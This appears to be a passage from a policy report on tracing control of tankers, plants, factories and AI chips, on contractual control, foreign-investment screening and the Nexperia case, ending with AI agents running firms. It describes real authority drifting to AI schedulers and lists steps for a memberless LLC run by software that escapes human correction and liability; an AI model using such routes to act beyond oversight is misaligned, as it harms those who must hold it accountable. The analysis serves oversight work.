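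C4ADS (2026) says ownership in the shadow fleet is almost entirely untraceable by design. That is a little too pessimistic given what its own analysts had found the year before, but they needed leaked data because official records would not have been enough. The Marshall Islands' company register discloses only a company's registration date, and Liberia's has no public records. C4ADS emailed Liberia's registry to ask for documents and got no answer.

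However, companies in secretive registers do not always have hidden owners. C4ADS also counts tankers whose beneficial owners in Greece are declared in a commercial database, including 419 with a registered owner in the Marshall Islands and 404 with one in Liberia. Shipowners also register companies in these places for tax and convenience, so an analyst who treated every Liberian company as suspicious would waste a lot of time.

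Who is on board or on site can provide evidence about control that is not in any register. *Eyes On The Crew*, an investigation by the journalism network OCCRP, found that dozens of men with security backgrounds had sailed alongside the ordinary crews of tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil. Their presence suggests that somebody wants to supervise the captains, but it does not prove who gives the orders.

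Sanctions bodies have also begun to target the firms that serve the ships. On 16 November 2026 the EU listed 12 people and 101 companies and other bodies. FleetLeaks' *EU Targets Russia's "Shadow Fleet" Network in Latest Sanctions* (2026) describes the round as aimed at ship managers and insurers. Targeting managers makes sense if competent ones are harder to replace than shell companies. But the ten largest managers handled only 29 per cent of the shadow fleet's oil in June 2026, so there seem to be many others. Kaca and Pastucha would go further and have the IMO require every ship to disclose its full chain of owner, operator and technical manager, though this would still leave out the charterers.

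### Power plants and factories

A power plant is easier to count than a tanker because it stays in one place and needs a visible connection to fuel or the grid, but several parties share control of it. A project company usually holds title and may hire a contractor to run the turbines. The grid operator can tell the plant when to generate, and the contracted buyer of its electricity may have even more control.

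Asset-level ownership databases are designed to link plants to their parent companies. Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that catalogues energy and heavy industry, publishes an ownership tracker that traces shareholdings from a plant's direct owner up to its parent companies. This can reveal that twenty plants with twenty local owners belong to one group, which takes much longer to find in national registers. Coverage is best for large sites. The organisation's coal data include generating units of 30 megawatts or more, and its steel data include plants that can make at least 500,000 tonnes a year.

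Other databases are less complete. The World Resources Institute's *Global Power Plant Database*, last updated in 2021, lists about 35,000 plants in 167 countries but gives no owner for roughly 40 per cent of them.

These databases also track ownership shares. If a buyer fully controlled a 600-megawatt plant through a chain like the motor factory's, multiplying the shares down the chain would credit the buyer with only about 80 megawatts. Where the top entry in the chain is a private company, the analyst still has to find out who owns it.

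Such databases cover ordinary factories less well. They include steelworks because there are relatively few of them and they pollute heavily. The motor factory is too small and unremarkable to be included, and a satellite image of its roof would not show whether the machines inside wind motors for drones or for washing machines. An analyst would have to combine company registers, customs records and site visits, one factory at a time.

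### AI chips

Unlike with tankers, analysts know who owns most AI chips but not where most of them are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce an international agreement on AI, draws on counts by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

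By contrast, Epoch has traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings. A determined search could find more, because Epoch looked only for large sites. The ownership figure may overstate how much anyone knows about control. Cloud companies own many chips and rent them out, so knowing who owns a chip is not enough to know whose programs it runs.

How well a search for data centres works depends heavily on their size. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping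 container and has no distinctive external features.

Electricity records likewise become less useful as sites get smaller. Inspectors could work through a list of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. But a 100-chip site draws about 100 kilowatts, which is normal for a mid-sized commercial customer, and the United States alone has millions of such customers.

The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. The paper concludes that if someone is, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. A million missing chips, if each were about as powerful as an H100, would fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips or 10,000 sites of 100, and the smaller sites would be almost impossible to find from the air.

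Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about tracking new chips from the factory. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the memory those chips need, so inspectors could record each chip before it goes into a building. This works equally well for large and small sites.

### Which assets are easiest to count and to attribute

| Asset | Counting it | Finding its controller |
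|---|---|---|
| Tankers | Easy: permanent numbers and known loading ports | Hard: disposable owners, frequent changes of manager, private charters |
| Large power plants | Easy: fixed, visible and well catalogued | Moderate: databases often reach a parent company, less often a person |
| Ordinary factories | Moderate: buildings are visible, but what they can make is not | Hard: little beyond company registers |
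| AI chips | Easy in total, hard by location below about 10 megawatts | Moderate: 78 per cent have a known corporate owner, but renters do not show |

Tankers and chips are easy to count largely because tankers have to load at known ports and chips come from a handful of suppliers. Ownership is clearer for chips than for tankers, partly because most chips belong to a few very large companies that have no reason to hide them. Chip ownership could become less clear if many small firms bought the chips instead.

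The twenty motor workshops are harder to trace because they have no permanent identification numbers, can buy copper and magnets from many suppliers, and can ship their motors by ordinary lorry. Someone who wanted to assemble productive capacity without revealing who was behind it would probably find small factories more convenient than ships or data centres.

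## Control through contracts instead of shares

Someone has control by contract when they can decide what a firm or its assets are used for because of an agreement with the firm, rather than because they own its shares or assets. The trading house that chooses the motor factory's manager under a loan agreement has this kind of control. A company that charters a tanker also has it, within limits. Such agreements are usually private. Economists have a theory of how much power these agreements can transfer, and accountants and competition authorities have rules for deciding when a contract amounts to control.

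### Who decides what a contract leaves open

No contract covers everything that might happen. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book. If the publisher later wants another print run that the contract does not mention, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart define ownership as this power, which they call the residual right of control. A specific right is one the contract spells out, such as the publisher's right to the copies already ordered.

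*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant signs a long contract for coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance, and ten years later the ash content turns out to matter. Low-ash coal costs the mine more to produce, and the contract allows it to deliver high-ash coal. The plant has no good alternative supplier, so the mine can charge a high price for switching. If the plant owned the mine, it could order the manager to dig low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refused. But the manager would then have less reason to look for better ways of running the mine, because the new owner could take much of the gain. Buying a supplier is therefore not always worthwhile.

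In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) treat ownership of an asset as a single right, the right to exclude other people from it. This gives the owner influence over workers who need the asset to do their jobs, because they have a reason to please whoever can deny them access. Hart and Moore also argue that a firm can get a share of another firm's profits by contract, and needs to buy the firm only if it wants control of the assets.

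A party that owns nothing can still get most of this control by collecting so many specific rights that the owner has little important left to decide, or by obtaining a clause that lets it decide whatever the contract does not foresee. Grossman and Hart think that listing every right one wants is often too expensive, and that firms buy other firms for this reason. The expense is less of an obstacle for a party that cares about only one or two decisions, such as who receives a factory's motors and how soon.

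Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the theory by arguing that rational parties could in principle design contracts that work around events they cannot describe in advance. According to VoxEU, an economics website, their argument led Hart to leave residual control rights out of nearly all his recent work. The argument is a problem for a theory of why firms exist, but it matters less to an analyst looking for a controller, because real contracts have gaps and somebody has to fill them.

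### What each kind of contract lets its holder decide

An exclusive purchase agreement gives one customer everything a factory makes. If the factory makes electric motors, the customer decides where they go and usually sets their specification, while the owner still hires the staff and runs the winding line. The customer cannot demand a second shift unless the contract provides for one, so a customer who might suddenly need more motors would want to reserve production time as well as motors.

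Under a tolling agreement, the customer supplies the inputs, takes the product and pays the owner a fee for the processing. At a gas-fired power plant, for example, the customer delivers the gas, takes the electricity and normally decides when the plant runs. The owner maintains the plant and receives a fixed payment for keeping it available. At the motor factory, the customer would send copper and magnets and collect motors. The factory's accounts would show processing fees but no purchases of copper or sales of motors, so an analyst relying on them could easily miss what the factory was making.

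Loan covenants are conditions that a borrower accepts with a loan, and many give the lender a veto. Grossman and Hart note, for example, that a firm may need its lender's permission to sell a machine that secures the loan. Other financing terms transfer control if business goes badly. Hart describes research by Kaplan and Strömberg on venture capital contracts, in which the investor may gain a majority of the votes or board seats if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. If the firm does very well, the investor gives up most of these rights. Investors normally want such terms to protect their money, but an investor who wanted control of a factory could set a target that it was likely to miss.

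A licence gives permission to use software, a patent or a design. The licensor cannot tell a factory what to make, but it can stop all production if the machines need its software to run. This power is close to the owner's right of exclusion in Hart and Moore's theory, and the only supplier of an essential part has similar power. If the software also assigns orders to machines, the licensor gains some control over how the factory runs.

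Under a management contract, the owner hires an outside operator to run the business, as many hotel owners do. The operator hires staff, sets prices and chooses suppliers for as long as the contract lasts. It also decides most matters the contract did not foresee, so it holds much of the residual control. Investment funds can work in a similar way. The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008) explains that the investment company that sets up a fund usually controls the businesses the fund buys, sometimes through an advisory agreement.

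Many Chinese companies listed abroad use a structure called a variable interest entity, in which contracts imitate ownership. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in industries such as internet services, so a company that wants foreign money creates a parent company, often in the Cayman Islands, and sells the parent's shares in New York or Hong Kong. The parent owns a subsidiary in China, but Chinese citizens, often the founders, own the business that holds the Chinese licences. They give the subsidiary the right to vote their shares, an option to buy them and a pledge over them. The business also pays the subsidiary fees that can absorb most of its profit. Some very large companies have operated this way for many years, so contracts can evidently give a great deal of control. Unlike a hidden controller, though, these companies describe the contracts to their investors.

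### Two legal tests that look past shares

IFRS 10 is an international accounting standard that determines which other firms a company must include in its group accounts. A company controls another firm if it meets three conditions:

- It has power over the firm's relevant activities, meaning those that significantly affect the firm's returns.
- It is exposed to returns that vary with the firm's performance.
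- It can use its power to affect those returns.

Power usually comes from a majority of votes, but it can also come from contracts. Rights that merely protect a lender, such as a veto over risky new debts, do not count as power. A supplier's dependence on its main customer does not by itself give the customer power either, but if the supplier also relies on that customer for funding or critical technology, this can be evidence of power. The standard interprets variable returns broadly. They include fixed interest, because the borrower might default, and benefits such as access to a scarce product. A controller who wants motors rather than dividends could therefore meet the second condition.

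EU merger law, by contrast, is meant to let competition authorities review a takeover before it harms customers. It defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" through rights, contracts or any other means, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers, gives the same definition. The European Commission does not have to show that anyone has used this influence or will use it. If the formal holder of a controlling stake is only a vehicle for someone else, the Commission attributes control to whoever has the real power. Its evidence can include contracts, family links and the source of the money. Under this law, firms can also merge without exchanging shares if contracts put them under a permanent single management and they become one economic unit, which may be true of the twenty motor workshops.

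The merger test does not require the controller to receive any returns, but the change of control must be lasting and the companies' turnover must exceed set thresholds. The Commission has also been cautious about finding control where a firm merely depends on a customer or lender. Under an earlier version of its notice, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, very important long-term supply agreements or credits may confer control in exceptional circumstances, if they are "coupled with structural links".

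### A plant whose controller owns no shares

Suppose a family owns all the shares in a plant that assembles battery packs. A financier has lent the plant €8 million and agreed to buy every pack it makes for ten years at cost plus 5 per cent. The financier also runs the software that orders the cells and sets each production line's schedule every morning. The family appoints the managers, who may override the schedule. But if an override delays a delivery, the financier can demand the whole loan back at once.

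Under IFRS 10, the relevant activities probably include choosing which packs to build, buying cells and selling the packs. Being the lender and only customer would not by itself give the financier power over these activities. If the managers could freely override the schedule, the software would just be a service and the family would keep control. However, rights count under IFRS 10 only if their holder has the practical ability to exercise them, and a financial penalty can take that ability away. Few managers would override the schedule to rearrange a day's work if they risked an €8 million demand. The financier also has variable returns from interest and a secure supply of packs, so it probably controls the plant, although another accountant might reasonably disagree.

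The result is less certain under the merger test. The loan and the contracts are evidence of decisive influence, and ten years is probably long enough to be lasting. But the financier has no shares or board seats, which are the most obvious structural links. The best comparison is with the investment funds, where the European Commission gives advisory agreements more weight if a fund's formal manager has no staff of its own to manage it. If the plant has dismissed its planners and nobody there can draw up a schedule, the financier is in a similar position to the fund's adviser. The Commission would still be unlikely to review the arrangement, because the plant would normally need an EU turnover of more than €100 million for the merger rules to apply.

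Neither test would expose a financier who wanted to stay hidden, because companies apply IFRS 10 to themselves, with auditors checking, and merging parties file their own notifications. The tests are more useful as checklists for an analyst who has obtained the contracts. An analyst without the contracts might still notice that every lorry leaving the plant goes to the same warehouse, but many honest suppliers also have only one customer.

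The managers might follow the software even without a penalty. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate but approves the subordinate's proposal when she knows too little to pick a better one. If *E* is the probability that the boss is informed and *e* the probability that the subordinate is, the probability that she approves a proposal she cannot judge is (1 − *E*) × *e*. A plant manager who has time to understand one schedule in ten, using software that always proposes one, would approve the other nine unexamined. Aghion and Tirole find that overwork and urgent decisions increase a subordinate's real authority, and both are common in a factory that needs a new schedule every morning. They also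 assume that the two parties' aims partly overlap. A manager who suspected that the financier had quite different aims would have reason to examine the schedules more closely.

### When the owner can refuse

The family still physically controls the plant, so it can disconnect the software, lock out the financier's staff and sell the packs to someone else. It would then owe damages and perhaps the whole loan, but in many countries a court is more likely to award money than to order the family to keep running the plant for the financier.

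Courts may also refuse to enforce the contract. Chinese companies that use variable interest entities routinely warn foreign investors of this risk, because the contracts exist to get around a legal restriction. Physical possession of a company's seals and papers can matter even more than legal rights. In 2010 the Taiwanese company GigaMedia said it had lost control of T2CN, its online games business in China, after the manager it had dismissed kept T2CN's seals and registration papers. A seal has much the same force in China as an authorised signature elsewhere, so whoever holds it can act in the company's name.

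A hidden controller also can't easily sue the family, because it would have to show the contracts to a judge. It has to rely on what it can withhold, such as credit, software or orders. How well this works depends on which side is harder to replace. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) describes how investors in the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, who then left and took many senior executives and some important clients with him. The investors owned the company but not the relationships that made it valuable. Hart likewise points out that buying the coal mine would achieve little if only its present manager could run it. If the battery plant could find another lender and another customer within a month, the financier would have much less control than its contracts suggest.

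The weaknesses of contractual control matter less if the controller needs it only briefly. EU merger law disregards temporary control, but someone who wants six weeks of a plant's output needs the contracts to hold only that long. By the time a court ruled on a breach, the output would be gone. Analysts concerned with warning time should therefore take seriously some short-term arrangements that a competition lawyer would ignore.

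### Whether AI moves control to the centre

Local managers have often kept their independence because they know things about their plant that no outsider does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI will erode this advantage and make central control more efficient. They are responding to the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that a central planner could never gather all the knowledge scattered among people on the spot. AI can turn more of that knowledge into data and software that a headquarters can copy, and it lets the headquarters take in much more information at once.

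Their model builds on the property-rights theory. A headquarters and two local managers each decide how much effort to invest, and the question is who should own the local assets. A multiplier λ measures how much more a manager's effort produces when the headquarters directs both assets together. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the effort's value that a manager could realise alone. The parties divide the proceeds by a standard bargaining formula. Leaving out what is the same in both cases, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 if the headquarters owns the assets and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Central ownership is therefore better whenever

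λ > 1 + 3α.

For example, if managers could realise a fifth of the value on their own, central ownership is always better when coordination makes their effort more than 1.6 times as productive. It can also be better below that level, for instance if the headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

This changes if the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred. The headquarters then cannot use an asset without its manager, so there is nothing to gain from central ownership, and the managers should own the assets. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the condition above applies again. In a version with *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* assets at a time, central ownership is better if

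λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

This condition, too, is sufficient but not necessary. For twenty workshops with α at 0.2, a λ above about 4.9 is enough if the headquarters can handle five of them, or above about 1.2 if it can handle all twenty. On this account, smaller gains from coordination are enough to justify taking control when a headquarters can process more information.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured λ or α for real workshops. The evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review mostly concerns older technology. In the 1980s, for example, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The review also reports that the four largest firms' share of American retail rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today, but that figure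 doesn't show who makes the decisions inside those firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future research whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions. They also accept that some control may stay local, because messages take time to travel, laws may require it, and even contracts between machines will have gaps.

Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could have the opposite effect. A franchise's headquarters holds much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as marketing skill, while a manual already covers many local decisions. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without the chain's help. This is a good objection, and AI seems likely to push different industries in different directions. The twenty workshops might become more independent if each had its own capable system, and easier to direct together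 if they all relied on one that somebody else ran.

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the headquarters takes control by owning the assets, which would often show up in shareholder records. The battery plant's financier could direct the plant less visibly, without buying any shares. Once the financier's software has learned what the plant's managers know, the financier can replace them more easily, and the family loses some of its power to refuse. The family would be in a much stronger position if it kept its own copy of the plant's data and could move to another supplier's software.

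## How foreign investment screening defines control

Investment screening is government review of deals that could give someone, usually a foreign buyer, control of a company or asset that matters for national security. It is the main existing system in which officials must decide who would direct a factory or power plant, often before the deal closes. They can demand contracts that an outside analyst would never see, and they can block the deal or attach conditions. Accountants and competition authorities assess control to protect investors and customers, whereas screeners assess it to learn what a new controller might do with the asset.

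### The American test

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment deals. The federal regulation it applies, eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity".

This power can be direct or indirect, so a buyer at the top of a chain of companies counts as holding it, whatever percentage results from multiplying the stakes along the chain. It also counts "whether or not exercised", so a foreign owner who has this power over a factory controls it even if they have never interfered. The power requires no minimum shareholding and can come from a majority of votes, a dominant minority, board seats, proxy votes, a special share, a contract, an arrangement to act together, or "other means".

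The regulation lists ten important matters. They include selling or leasing the main assets, closing or moving production facilities, choosing new lines of business, entering or ending significant contracts, and appointing senior managers. A veto over such a matter can be enough. Some standard protections for minority shareholders are not, such as a veto over selling the whole company. The worked examples show how little the size of a stake may matter:

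| Stake | What comes with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of a partnership | Sole authority over all important matters | Yes |
| 7% | Right to end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | Irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No |
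| 50%, split among five foreign investors | Informal arrangement to vote together | Yes, jointly |
| 50%, split among five foreign investors | No arrangement | No |

The trading house chooses the motor factory's manager and approves the factory's large orders, so it has power over two of the ten matters without owning any shares. If the trading house were foreign and the factory American, it would probably meet the definition of control. Ordinary loans are exempt from review, but a loan may not be if it gives the lender the kind of say an investor would have.

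The investor must also be a foreign person, a term that covers foreign citizens, governments and companies, and any firm they control. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), many unrelated foreigners hold 45 per cent of a company and Americans hold the rest. The company is not a foreign person, but it would become one if a single foreign investor controlled it.

A 2018 US law extended reviews to some investments that do not give the investor control. The US Treasury Department's *Final FIRRMA Regulations Part 800* describes these as investments that give a foreigner certain access to information, certain rights, or involvement in a business's substantive decisions. The business must deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For example, a foreigner who buys 3 per cent of a chip designer and gets a board observer seat could face review.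 The investor must still acquire some equity, so the extension does not cover a customer or software supplier that has none.

Filing is mostly voluntary, but it is compulsory for some deals in critical technology and for some state-backed investors who acquire a substantial interest. The eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the minimum for such an interest at 25 per cent of the votes.

### The British and European versions

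Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 relies more on numerical thresholds. Ministers can review a deal that takes an investor's shares or votes above 25 per cent, above 50 per cent, or to 75 per cent or more. They can also review a deal that lets the investor pass or block company resolutions or materially influence the company's policy. Material influence requires no particular shareholding. Buyers must give advance notice of larger share deals in listed sensitive sectors, of which there were 17 when the Act took effect in 2022. They need not report a deal that gives them only material influence, so officials may have to find the least visible kind of control themselves.

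The Act goes further than American law in two respects. First, it covers assets, including land, equipment and industrial know-how, as well as companies. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, or to direct how others use it, to a greater extent than before. The first deal that ministers blocked, in July 2022, was a licence for the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology, which involved no shares. Second, the Act applies to British buyers too, so ministers could in principle review a British investor's purchase of a British motor factory.

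In the EU, each member state screens investments itself and makes the final decision. A 2019 regulation coordinates this screening but does not require any country to do it. The regulation covers investments that create lasting and direct links with a European company, including those that allow effective participation in its management or control. In December 2025 the Council and the European Parliament agreed on a replacement that would make every member state screen investments in a common set of sensitive areas, such as dual-use goods and semiconductors. It would also cover purchases by EU companies that foreigners control. Member states get 18 months to prepare after the new regulation enters into force, so the 2019 rules still apply in December 2026 and will remain in effect well into 2027.

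### Removing direction and leaving ownership

Screening rarely stops a deal. In 2025, CFIUS handled 207 full notices and 140 short declarations, and investigated 114 of the notices in depth. Presidential orders prohibited two of those deals, and the parties abandoned seven more because CFIUS could find no remedy or they rejected the one it proposed. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report Key Takeaways* (2026) notes that the number of deals effectively blocked rose, although CFIUS still cleared most without conditions. Britain received 1,143 notifications in the year to March 2025, and ministers issued 17 final orders, which either block a deal or attach conditions to it.

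CFIUS cleared 15 of the 2025 notices with a mitigation agreement, in which the parties accept conditions in return for approval. Some conditions only keep foreigners away from certain technology or data, but others take away much of the foreign investor's power to direct the company while leaving it as owner. Under a proxy agreement, the owner keeps the shares and the profits but gives its votes to government-approved American citizens. These proxy holders run the business and need the owner's consent only for a few major steps, such as a merger or sale. A voting trust also transfers legal title to the shares. A special security agreement is milder because it lets the owner keep a representative on the board, alongside independent directors who guard sensitive work.

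A government can also take some control over a company's decisions. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" that lets the president veto steps such as moving production abroad. Nippon Steel owns the mills and can run them day to day, but it can't decide everything they are used for.

These agreements and conditions need continual supervision. CFIUS was monitoring 234 of them at the end of 2025, and its agencies reported 40 site visits that year, enough to cover at most about one in six. Otherwise the agencies rely on company reports, outside auditors and security officers inside the firms. This may work for a large company with a reputation to protect, but much less well for an owner who intends to cheat.

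### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025), the Dutch economics minister's letter to parliament, gives a timeline that begins in 2017, when the chipmaker NXP sold Nexperia to Chinese investors. Wingtech acquired a majority in December 2019. The Netherlands had no general screening law then, and the one it introduced in 2023 applies only to deals since September 2020. Britain, however, used its own screening law in 2022 to make Nexperia sell a chip factory in Newport, Wales.

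Nexperia approached the Dutch ministry in late 2023 to discuss how to ease security concerns. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that the company might lose access to the US market if Zhang Xuezheng stayed on as chief executive, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Zhang also controls Wingtech.

On 18 September 2025, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs received the first reports that money, technology and know-how were moving out of the group to a foreign company that Zhang controlled and largely owned. Karremans adds that there were advanced plans to close or greatly shrink Nexperia's European sites once enough had moved. He issued his order under the Goods Availability Act on 30 September. The ministry told parliament that, of the measures it had examined, only this 1952 law was suitable and proportionate.

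The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could block or reverse harmful decisions. Normal production was to continue. The minister insisted in a letter to parliament that the state was only a supervisor and had not taken control (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). That is a fair description of the intention, but under the American definition, a foreign investor with the same vetoes would almost certainly control the company.

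On 1 October several board members went to court, and the next day the court took its first measures against Zhang and Wingtech. On 4 October China responded with an export control aimed at Nexperia, which required a licence for deliveries from its Chinese sites. The company was vulnerable because it makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, then package and test them. Licences were slow and uncertain. Customers ran short of chips, and some stopped production, including Honda at a plant in Mexico.

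China began granting exemptions in November after talks with the United States, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. Nexperia still has to tell the ministry if it moves equipment or knowledge between its sites. By March 2026, carmakers had found ways around the shortage, according to *Europe's chip crisis* (CMS, 2026).

The company remained split. Its Chinese business found other sources of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant, Yicai Global reports, while the Dutch side has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. Nexperia booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports that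 the Dutch side's revenue still grew 9.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $389 million.

Chinese and Dutch courts are issuing conflicting orders. Wingtech is suing in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and to regain control of Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The Dongguan court has frozen Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan. In its November 2026 ruling, the Amsterdam court called Wingtech's conduct an abuse of law and told it to withdraw two of its Dongguan claims, Evertiq reports. Wingtech plans to appeal. It says the court-appointed officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors take control of the rest. The officials deny seeking to divide Nexperia, and its interim chief executive has said the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim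 CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

Ownership has hardly changed. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) describes Nexperia as still holding 100 per cent of its main Chinese company. An ownership chart would therefore still connect Wingtech to the Chinese plants through Nexperia in Nijmegen, although orders no longer pass down that chain. A state can take away an owner's power to direct a company within days, but only where its courts can enforce their orders.

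The case also suggests that information about how a company is run can give a warning that information about its owners does not. The Dutch government had known for years who owned Nexperia, but it acted when it learned what the chief executive was doing with the company's assets. It drafted an order in twelve days but did not manage to keep the Chinese half of the company working with the rest. Critics can fairly say that an order meant to secure the supply of chips set off a shortage. The minister replies that without the order, the company's European wafer production would soon have disappeared. That is plausible if the plans were as advanced as he says, but the court's investigators have yet to establish what happened.

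### Applying the tests to AI-run firms

Screening usually starts with a transaction involving a foreign person. A purchase like Iraq's takeover of a British toolmaker in the 1980s would face review today, but foreign investors and customers can gain productive capacity without buying a company. A foreign investor who builds a new motor factory in the United States has not acquired an American business, so CFIUS generally cannot review the factory unless the land is near a sensitive site. A customer who signs a contract for all of a company's motors has not acquired the company either.

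Changing the AI system that runs a domestic firm is even less like the transactions that foreign investment screening usually covers. The shareholders, directors and premises stay the same. American law does not treat an AI system as a person, foreign or domestic, and if a foreign company supplies the system, the firm has only bought a service.

Lawmakers could probably adapt the tests to AI-run firms. The American definition already covers contracts and "other means", and its list of important matters closely matches the decisions an AI agent would make in running a factory. Shares need not change hands either, since the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile dates some deals from "a change in rights" that could give control. British law already covers domestic buyers and rights to direct the use of equipment. A new rule could therefore require strategic plants to give notice before they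 give a new AI provider power over suppliers, customers or production. Nexperia's remaining duty to report when it moves equipment or knowledge is a precedent for supervision without a sale.

Screeners also check whether foreign buyers are acting under common direction. CFIUS considers whether an investor is making several acquisitions in one sector or supply chain. For 2025, CFIUS and the intelligence agencies examined 166 deals involving critical technology companies for signs of a coordinated strategy, but the conclusions are classified.

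The first argument against adaptation is the number of cases regulators would have to handle. If 5,000 plants each made a major change to their AI system four times a year, regulators would receive 20,000 filings a year, nearly 60 times as many as CFIUS handled in 2025. They would also have to find the firms that did not file. In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of possible deals that nobody had reported to it, looked closely at 90, and asked for a filing in nine. Most of the rest were probably harmless, but a controller who wanted to stay hidden would try to look harmless too.

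Control can pass to an AI system without any event to report. Suppose managers review every production schedule in January and almost none by December, because the schedules have been good. They keep the right to overrule the system, and no contract has changed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the managers still have formal authority, but the system has gained real authority. A regulator who waits for a change in rights will miss this shift.

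The remedies may not transfer well to AI-run firms either. A proxy board works because its members can run the company without the foreign owner. If they depend on an AI system to know what the factory needs, giving them the owner's votes achieves little. They would need to be able to switch to another system or run the factory without one.

The definition of control seems easy to adapt, but the trigger seems much harder. Regulators could reduce the number of filings by ignoring routine updates and asking only about changes in who can give the system instructions. They could also start with large power plants and data centres, which are few enough to supervise. That would leave out the twenty motor workshops, each too small to qualify, and a threshold low enough to include them would also cover thousands of harmless firms.

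## Firms owned by people and directed by AI agents

In most places an AI agent cannot own a company or sit on its board, but it can run the company's ordinary business under existing law. A standard summary of American agency law from 2006, which the law professor Shawn Bayern quotes in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions unexpectedly. So a motor factory that lets an AI agent order copper has to pay for the copper.

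Delaware's *General Corporation Law* and the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state laws, both require every director to be a natural person. One purpose of having people in charge is to give courts someone to hold accountable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that officers can be personally liable for what they do on a company's behalf, whereas an AI system has no body or feelings through which the law could punish it. But the Delaware rule only governs who may sit on the board, so a director who approves every schedule an agent proposes, without understanding any of them, still satisfies it.

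### A company without members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a more flexible American form, with members in place of shareholders. It does not need a board, and its operating agreement sets out who decides what. Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, argues that an LLC can continue with no members at all and software in charge. The founder would proceed as follows:

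1. The founder forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. Business owners already accept something similar when software calculates their pay by a formula that nobody follows in detail.
3. The founder transfers the program to the company, along with the money or property it needs to trade.
4. The agreement overrides the rule that would otherwise end the company. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act that dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but the act lets the agreement change this. New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement gives.
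5. The founder resigns as a member.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but no member remains who could amend the agreement. In states that do not allow an LLC without members, the founder could form two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. One reason to do this is to avoid blame. *Human Indignity* (2018) cites the legal scholar LoPucki's point that people may limit their civil and criminal liability for a program's acts by giving up control of it at launch.

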